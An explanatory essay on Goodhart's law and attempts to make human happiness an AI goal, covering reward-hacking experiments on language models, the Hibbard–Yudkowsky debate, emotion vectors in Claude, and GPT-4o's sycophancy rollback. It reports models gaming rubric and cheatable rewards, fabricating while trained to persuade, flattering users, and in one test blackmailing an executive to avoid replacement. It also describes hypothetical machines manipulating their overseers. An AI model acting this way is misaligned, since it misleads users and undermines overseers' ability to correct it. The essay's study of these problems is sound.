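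This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this happens. High scores may be partly luck. A pattern that holds in ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones. Someone may raise the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as coaching does. And other people may exploit the fact that the score is a target.

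The damage from optimising only the measurable part depends on the errors in the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a score as the true goal plus an error, and studies what happens as the cutoff for accepting scores rises. If the goal and the error follow bell curves and are independent, and the goal has three times the variance of the error, then the goal accounts for about three quarters of the score at very high scores. The paper calls this form of Goodhart's law benign because the goal keeps rising with the score, even though the score becomes less and less useful for ranking the top cases.

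The result is much worse if errors are occasionally enormous, because the highest scores are then mostly error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form by making large errors most likely where the goal is low. In one version, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter.

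If Ana answers 7 when she means 6, the error is small, and ordinary errors like this probably do little harm. A manager who frightens unhappy staff into answering 10 causes large errors, concentrated where happiness is lowest. A modeller can't tell from the theory which kind of error a particular survey will have, and the kind may change once people know that the score is a target.

### A slightly wrong definition of happiness

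Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that even a very good definition of happiness might not be good enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Yudkowsky imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and claims that if someone starts changing it, the value an AI system creates by following it "falls off rapidly". He also gives examples of single omissions that would be disastrous. A system whose specification left out boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, one that left out contact with reality might put everyone in a simulation, and one that left out consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing beings that feel nothing.

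Carlsmith doesn't know of a rigorous argument for the general claim. The closest he has seen goes roughly like this:

1. A slightly wrong goal agrees with the right one in familiar cases.
2. A system that optimises extremely hard searches far beyond familiar cases, where the two goals no longer agree.
3. So the state that is best by the wrong goal is no better, by the right goal, than a state picked at random.
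4. A random arrangement of matter contains almost nothing of value.

The second step is the weak one. As Carlsmith notes, it needs an explanation of when and why the two goals diverge. In the worked example, a goal that gives well-being half its proper weight is quite wrong, yet maximising it completely still gives 95% of the best value. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of slight differences are of a rather specific kind. Each removes something entirely, which is more like leaving well-being out than giving it the wrong weight.

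Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much. People's values differ from each other, and some of his friends would be content with the kinds of future that Yudkowsky thinks are worthless. If every small difference in values made a future worthless, most people's ideal futures would be worthless by each other's standards, which he doesn't believe. A defender could answer that people resemble each other in the ways that matter, but would then have to say which small differences are harmless.

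Some small errors are ruinous, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example in which a system should reach a final goal but also gets a small reward for a means to it. Reaching the goal brings a large reward once, after which the system must go through a very long period with little reward. Staying at the means brings a twentieth of that large reward at every step, which is more on average, so the system never goes on to the goal. A program that got a small reward for holding money, as well as a reward for the happiness money can buy, might never spend any.

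The argument seems to show that a slight error can destroy most of the value, but not that slight errors usually do. It also assumes extreme optimisation by a system that nobody can correct, so it applies much less to a scheduling tool that a firm reviews every month. Where it applies, it counts against maximising output at least as much as against maximising an imperfect definition of happiness.

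### Experiments on language models

These arguments use invented numbers and idealised optimisers, but experiments with language models can partly check them. Researchers already knew that optimising a stand-in can backfire. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that optimising a learned reward too far lowered the score on a better one. More recent experiments test what happens to the particular qualities a reward leaves out.

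Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single correct answer that a program can check. Researchers therefore write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each question. A grader model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the model being trained learns to give answers that score well.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in this way on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. They then asked three much stronger models from different companies to compare its answers with those of the original model. In the medical test with an accurate grader, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings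 on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the losses were:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the answer to be true or to avoid something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. During training, the answers became longer and made more false claims.

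More accurate grading reduced the problem but didn't solve it. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned medical credit that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Better grading also roughly halved the loss of overall quality, but it could not reward the model for anything that no criterion mentioned. Similarly, a firm that measures output more precisely still isn't measuring morale.

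Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are themselves models and may share the graders' blind spots, and that they trained only once in each set-up. They also haven't shown that the one-sided rubrics caused the decline, because they didn't train on better balanced ones for comparison.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, come closer to testing whether including a crude term is better than leaving it out. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on 6,400 chat questions with different rewards. One reward was a single overall score, with no list of criteria, from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat answers, averaged over the last third of training.

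| Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.8 |
| Rubric, with a plain average of its categories | 64.8 |
| Rubric alone | 67.4 |
| Rubric, with its categories put on the same scale first | 72.5 |
| Overall preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Both, after removing what they have in common | 79.6 |

When the model was optimised on the rubric alone, its benchmark score reached 70.8 and then fell while its rubric score kept rising, as in the worked example. Its answers also became steadily less concise, a quality that few of the criteria covered. Using a single, vague preference score instead gave a benchmark result almost ten points higher, and using both gave the best result. This supports including a rough measure of what the rubric leaves out. However, the benchmark also compares answers as a whole, so the comparison probably overstates the preference score's advantage.

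Equal weights don't guarantee balance either. The plain average did worse than the original rubric because categories with widely varying scores dominated the total. A modeller who weights happiness and income equally could make the same mistake if one varies much more than the other.

Other experiments concern rewards that depend on how people react. *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on people's immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that takes simulated later consequences into account. Immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at the time but lower ratings in hindsight and less real benefit. This result bears most directly on happiness because it suggests that rewarding models for how pleased people are now can work against how well things go for them.

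*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for changing a listener's beliefs. After training, the number of misaligned strategies had risen by more than 25% and fabrications per game had more than quadrupled, although some fabrications may have been mistakes rather than deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media, where better performance consistently came with more misaligned behaviour.

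Whether a model exploits a faulty reward depends partly on the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a reward that they could cheat and kept the true reward for checking. Some models abandoned correct solutions and cheated instead. But Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after training on examples that included cheating, and several smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that even the strongest models scored well on the visible reward in simple test worlds while doing worse on hidden safety goals, without any training on those tasks.

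### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything not included in its goal. In the worked example, a program that had to keep well-being at 5 could use only the idle units, and it would stop at 5 and 5, the best division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, any gain in a suitably chosen goal is a real gain. But the system then has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. To keep well-being at 5, the program has to detect changes in well-being, so the firm has to supply much of what it left out.

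Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its goal. Suppose a program assigns a 50% probability that well-being matters fully and 50% that it doesn't matter at all. If the program maximises expected value, it gives well-being half weight and chooses 8 and 2, for a true value of 4.24. This works only if the right goal is among the possibilities the program includes, and a program with no term for well-being can't assign any probability to that goal. A related method is to combine several imperfect rewards. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why this can reduce reward hacking. Combining rewards should help most when they have different faults, because averaging five questionnaires doesn't correct for coaching that raises all their scores equally.

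Weak optimisation means not pushing the score as far as it will go. *Embedded Agency* describes choosing actions at random from a set that people already trust. One version picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary actions. If one ordinary action in a thousand is disastrous, the risk of disaster is then at most one in a hundred, however misleading the score is. The method assumes ordinary actions are mostly safe, and it gives up any better actions that a more thorough search would have found. A system that makes thousands of such choices would also need a much lower risk for each.

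*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the reward criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. When Xia and colleagues tried this, the late chat score rose from 67.4 to at most 69.5. The method makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't restore a quality that no criterion covers.

The last remedy is to let people change the goal as they see the results. At the start of the worked example, an extra unit of output is worth more than an extra unit of well-being, so the firm rewards output. Once both reach 5, they matter equally, and the firm stops the program. Nobody has to measure well-being exactly, as long as someone can judge which of the two matters more at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections of this kind can guarantee improvement, but their proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources,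 changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

People also need to be able to see what is happening to the omitted quality. A manager whose reports cover only output would see output rise steadily from 1 to 10 and never find a reason to intervene.

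## Attempts to make happiness a goal of AI systems

A firm that worries about ignoring happiness could make happiness itself the goal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something like this for AI in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He then spent several years defending the idea against Eliezer Yudkowsky, repeatedly changing how the machine would find out who was happy as Yudkowsky described ways each new version could go wrong.

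### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought that any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines a motive instead. His plan used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever behaviour earns it a reward:

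1. Simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers build the finished recogniser permanently into a much more intelligent machine.
3. That machine gets a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy.
4. It also learns to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions count towards its reward.

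Nobody has to define happiness in this plan, because the machine's category of happiness covers whatever the recogniser accepts. The objections to the plan went well beyond the fact that faces are unreliable signs of feeling even in everyday life.

Hibbard himself warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because it might reward the machine for letting unhappy people die. Suppose Ana's happiness is 8 and Ben's is 2:

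| | Average of the living | Average if the dead count as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both alive | 5 | 5 |
| Ben dead | 8 | 4 |

The last column follows Hibbard's 2004 suggestion, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, to keep counting people after death at the unhappiest possible value. This removes the reason to kill Ben, but taken literally, it creates a reason to discourage births, since everyone who is born will eventually be counted as zero forever. Hibbard also wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, just as a mother attends most to the child who needs her most. He thought the public should settle such details through politics. Neither adjustment changes what the machine counts as happiness, which is what Yudkowsky criticized.

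### Mannequins and long-term prediction

Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He wrote that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that only a stupid machine would behave like that. In his view, intelligence means using a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of one's actions. An intelligent machine would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs.

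This seems a good answer to the drug but not to the mannequins. Suppose the recogniser gives a score from 0 to 10 each year, and the machine can choose between three futures:

| Future | Score in the first year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that soon stops working | 10 | 28 |
| A good human life | 7 | 70 |
| Mannequins that never stop smiling | 10 | 100 |

A short-sighted machine has no reason to prefer a good life to the drug, while a far-sighted one rejects the drug because it predicts nine bad years with a score of 2. But if the recogniser accepts mannequins, the far-sighted machine has more reason to build them than the short-sighted one, because better prediction helps a machine get more of what its goal rewards without correcting the goal.

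Hibbard also offered two human examples. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values later grow into a much richer attachment. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, yet it would never occur to him to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording". The examples show that a mind can start with simple rewards and end up caring about a person. But human brains may be disposed to develop in that way, so the examples are weak evidence about intelligent machines in general. The second example also suggests that Hibbard valued more than the sound of his wife's voice.

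Hibbard's stronger reply was that Yudkowsky's argument works against any definition that ties a value to something observable. Yudkowsky's own institute avoided the problem by leaving its key value words undefined, which in Hibbard's view let designers interpret them however they liked. A modeller defining the category Happiness faces the same choice between a strict test that encourages cheating and a vague description that people can interpret to suit themselves.

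### Telling things apart and sorting them

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. He replaced the mannequins with smiley faces, asking whether a machine that used a network trained to recognise smiling people would end up covering the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused Hibbard's plan with a crude neural network that the US Army supposedly once used, ignored the newer version of the plan, and assumed that engineers who could build a superintelligence would build a recogniser that couldn't recognise what any person can. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this last assumption was contradictory, because the machine in Yudkowsky's story is clever enough to control a galaxy but can't distinguish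 a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky's (2006) email *Re: Two draft papers* answered that the machine could tell the pictures apart. Even a trivial program can detect a single-dot difference between two pictures. The important question is whether the machine puts both pictures in the category that earns a reward, and nothing in a picture determines which category it belongs to.

The Army story illustrates the point, although Yudkowsky says it may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky adds that a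 network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same examples.

A little arithmetic shows how much the examples leave open. A black-and-white picture with only three dots can take 8 forms, and there are 256 ways to sort those 8 pictures into smiles and non-smiles:

```
possible pictures               2³ = 8
ways to sort them               2⁸ = 256
ways left after 6 labels        2² = 4
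```

Even when a teacher has labelled six of the eight pictures, four ways of sorting all eight still fit those labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining two. Yudkowsky's own example uses pictures 256 dots wide and 256 high, of which there are 2^65,536. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. If its bias differs from ours, it can match our labels on every example and still classify a molecular smiley face differently.

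In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard replied that people face the same problem and manage well. They agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another, and practically everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted that people disagree about some cases and that no machine could match everybody.

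This reply relies on its last condition, that the reward depends on whether living people agree. If it does, a capable machine will learn what they agree about. But engineers then have to build a detector for agreement, and a machine could satisfy it in unintended ways too.

### Human agreement as a second layer

By then Hibbard had already replaced the permanent recogniser with one that never stops learning. His 2004 design has two layers:

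```
Layer 1:  learns who is human and who is happy
          reward: the people it currently recognises agree with it

Layer 2:  learns how to act in the world
          reward: people are happy, according to layer 1
```

This was an improvement because people could object if layer 1 began to accept smiley faces, and their objections would correct it. Nobody could have corrected errors in the 2001 recogniser once the machine was running.

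Yudkowsky thought the change only moved the problem. Layer 1 has to recognise agreement, so the machine might now fill the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers that say "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could answer that layer 1 would have to count the first loudspeaker as human before its vote mattered, and the existing humans would vote against that.

A more serious weakness seems to be that layer 2 can act on the people who correct layer 1. The machine gets more reward if those people are easily pleased and quick to agree, so it could flatter, pressure or alter them to make them that way, even if it never mistakes a loudspeaker for a person.

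### "Magical categories"

Yudkowsky stated the argument most fully in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. He uses the term for a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that a designer expects to produce all the behaviour she wants. The essay also explains why people find the problem so hard to see.

People draw the boundaries of such categories to suit a purpose, often without noticing. Someone cataloguing paintings will say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint, while someone choosing a goal for a superintelligence will say that a painted smile obviously doesn't count. Their answers depend on what they want, which a set of labelled photographs doesn't show.

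New technology also creates cases that no earlier example covers. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. A machine could not have learned how to classify her from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, since nobody there was on life support and the people labelling the pictures would never have considered the question. A superintelligence could create strange cases much faster than courts can debate them.

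The essay also contains a separate argument, which assumes that the recogniser accepts exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can force their faces into permanent smiles. The machine has learned the category correctly, and its designers' mistake was to reward it for smiles when they cared about something else.

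A designer can fail by teaching a category other than the one intended, or by choosing the wrong category to teach. Hibbard's point about human consensus addresses the first risk but not the second, in which a designer teaches "smile" perfectly but should have taught something else.

### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard later published a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. By then he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction" instead of their smiles, but he now accepted that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He described his published proposals from 2001, 2004 and 2008 as superseded.

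This concession concerns a machine that alters people to make them easy to satisfy. Such a machine may recognise people and satisfaction perfectly, and the altered people may really be satisfied, so the concession isn't quite an admission that Yudkowsky was right about smiley faces. The case is much closer to the drug he mentioned in 2003 and the forced smiles of 2008. It also resembles that of someone whom poverty has taught to be content with very little.

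Hibbard's later work tried to fix the goal in stages. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) deals with machines that fool their own sensors. If a program's reward depends on how many smiles its camera records, the program can raise its reward by hanging a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens. Hibbard proposes that the program learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, and that its goal be defined by what is true in that model. The photograph then doesn't help the program, as long as its model includes the photograph. Hibbard acknowledges that designers have to assume something about the world to define such a goal, and that the method won't work in every conceivable environment.

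A program with a good model of Ana could still change her. Hibbard began with one value that seemed easy to observe, but his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that the key to avoiding harmful side effects is for machines to learn the whole set of human values accurately.

Yudkowsky thinks this retreat is typical. His short and partly unfinished wiki entry, *Happiness maximizer*, sketches it from smiley faces to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally a machine that does what its designers mean. At each step, the claim that designers could "just make it maximise this" becomes less convincing.

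### Have learned models answered the objection?

Today's AI systems learn fuzzy human categories from examples far better than most people expected in 2008. Some critics conclude that *Magical Categories* was wrong. They often quote its comparison with chess, where it ridicules the idea of building a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Networks have since learned board games in much this way. One network in the Go program AlphaGo won 85% of its games against a strong rival program without looking any moves ahead.

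Defenders of the essay reply that AlphaGo's full strength also depended on searching through possible moves. A further difference, which seems to matter more for happiness, is that no rule determines who is happy. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a network can practise on millions of correctly labelled games.

The critics also object to the argument from the number of possible categories. An astronomical number of categories fit any set of examples, but the one a network learns isn't random. If networks' inductive biases usually resemble ours, the number of bad categories hardly matters. This objection seems right, but we can't tell from these systems' successes in ordinary situations whether their biases would still resemble ours in very strange ones.

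Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing knowing what happiness is with pursuing it. A current chatbot will say no if asked whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a happy one. A defender of Yudkowsky can point out that a system trained to give answers people like would say no whatever its other inclinations. A confidence trickster, similarly, knows what makes his victims happy but doesn't have their happiness as his goal. The chatbot's answer is therefore good evidence that it has the concept of happiness, but poor evidence about how it would act with more power.

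Some defenders go further and say that Yudkowsky never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, only that it would care about them. His 2008 essay doesn't fully support this. It describes the real problem as "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of a category like "good" when no set of examples fully covers it. Evidence that networks learn such boundaries well counts against that part of the essay, but not against the part about the perfect smile recogniser.

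Hibbard's plan also required engineers to train a good recogniser of happiness before using it as the goal of something more powerful. A good concept of happiness would come too late if machines acquired it only after they had become too powerful to change. Language models now have a fairly good concept while people can still retrain them, which is more favourable to a plan like Hibbard's than either man had reason to expect. A sceptic can reply that a concept good enough for conversation may not be good enough to maximise, especially since people's own ideas of a good life change when they think harder about it.

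### How a language model represents "happy"

Researchers can now look for the concept inside a model and test whether it affects what the model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They took 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. While the model processed the stories, they recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. They then calculated a direction for each emotion:

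```
"happy" vector  =  average activity over the happy stories
                   −  average activity over all the emotions
```

The researchers also removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text. The result is a learned category of happiness that nobody defined, and its activity changes in sensible ways. Activity along the "happy" vector rose when a user wrote that her daughter had just taken her first steps. Other vectors also responded to meaning, not just to cheerful or gloomy words. In one message, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, although the user still claimed to feel great.

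The vectors also influence the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activity while it read about some of the options. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those options by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, a gain of that size means the model would choose an option about 77% of the time over one it had previously chosen equally often. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the scores by 303 points.

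*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that the directions for emotions in language models are consistent across datasets and languages. Steering the models along these directions worked even in Hindi, where the effect was weakest. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts were which all agreed that steering between joy and anger had changed the tone as intended. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones turned into garbled swearing. Both studies mostly concern the emotional tone of text, which is different from knowing what makes a person's life go well.

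Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters to the text at that point, not the lasting state of any one character, so the "happy" vector is not a good gauge of anyone's happiness. They also tried to train a detector for emotions that a speaker feels but doesn't express. It did well on test dialogues like those it had learned from, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. So a firm couldn't find out whether Ana is happy by having a model read her emails and checking its "happy" vector.

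The results also don't show that the model is happy. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings don't imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that representing the concept of an emotion isn't the same as having the emotion, even when the representation affects behaviour. A model that predicts human writing needs a concept of joy to predict what joyful characters do, and that alone would explain why steering works.

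The most useful experiment for anyone who wants to make happiness a goal measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters and said he was now afraid to paint them. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. When steered towards "loving", it called his ability a "profound gift" and encouraged him to paint happier scenes. The second reply sounds much kinder, but it reinforces his false belief that his paintings predict disasters.

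Engineers also can't simply turn the pleasant vectors down. In a different test, an earlier version of the model had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Adding the "calm" vector made blackmail much rarer but also made the model more sycophantic. A designer who used one of these vectors as a stand-in for good behaviour would improve one behaviour and worsen another.

### When users' approval became a reward

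OpenAI had a version of this problem in a commercial product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. It withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update.

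Like Hibbard's smile, a thumbs-up is a quick sign that someone is pleased now. In this case, rewarding it apparently made the model worse for the people giving the ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain, but its explanation fits what one would expect from rewarding immediate approval. Hibbard's advice to give more weight to the long term would have helped if the company had been able to measure how its users were doing months later.

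OpenAI has since made changes aimed at users' well-being. In August 2025 it added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they stayed. That October it reported that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the quality of answers, not how people fared afterwards.

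### Measures, formal definitions and written principles

Organisations that want AI systems to respect well-being now pursue this goal in at least three ways, which differ mainly in how much they try to measure.

The most direct approach is to choose indicators of well-being and collect data on them. Under IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that the engineering body IEEE published in 2020, developers identify whom a system affects, measure their well-being and repeat the process as the system changes. The indicators cover areas such as life satisfaction, feelings, health, work and community. The document doesn't set a score that a system must reach, and developers can carry out the assessment themselves. A completed assessment shows that a developer looked for effects on well-being, but the developer would also need a comparison with similar people who didn't use the system to show that it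 caused any improvement.

Benchmarks are a quicker way to assess chatbots. HumaneBench, released by the group Building Humane Technology in 2025, tests chatbots in hundreds of scenarios and uses other language models to help judge whether the answers protect the user's well-being. Its developers reported that many chatbots began to give harmful answers when told to disregard well-being, which suggests that operators can easily remove this protection. However, the benchmark scores only the chatbots' answers and does not measure how they affect users' lives.

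IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard for robots and automated systems, is a formal ontology that defines terms for norms, ethical principles, privacy, transparency, accountability and ethical violations, and connects them with logical rules. A reasoning program can check whether the description of a robot contradicts these rules, but not whether the description is true. If nobody records that a care robot has been frightening a patient, the description may still be consistent with the rules.

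Written principles can make well-being a goal without specifying how to measure it. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' well-being and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It also warns against flattery and against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The constitution contains no scale or formula for well-being. Anthropic uses the document in training and is also the main judge of whether its models follow it.

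Evidence about whether this works is indirect. Sofroniew and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates that version of the constitution, was rarely extremely sycophantic but sometimes failed to push back clearly on implausible claims. They also compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Both versions were given a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust before expressing concern, while the later one began with the concern.

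On messages like this, post-training moved the model's internal activity away from exuberant emotions and towards gloomier ones. If Anthropic had rewarded the model for sounding happy or for making users feel good immediately, the shift would probably have gone the other way. The comparison can't separate the effect of written principles from that of the rest of post-training.

A principle such as "care about the user's well-being" also relies on the model to supply the meaning of "well-being", which Yudkowsky would call a magical category. The principle works to the extent that the model's learned concept matches what people mean, including in cases that its writers did not anticipate and the training examples did not cover.
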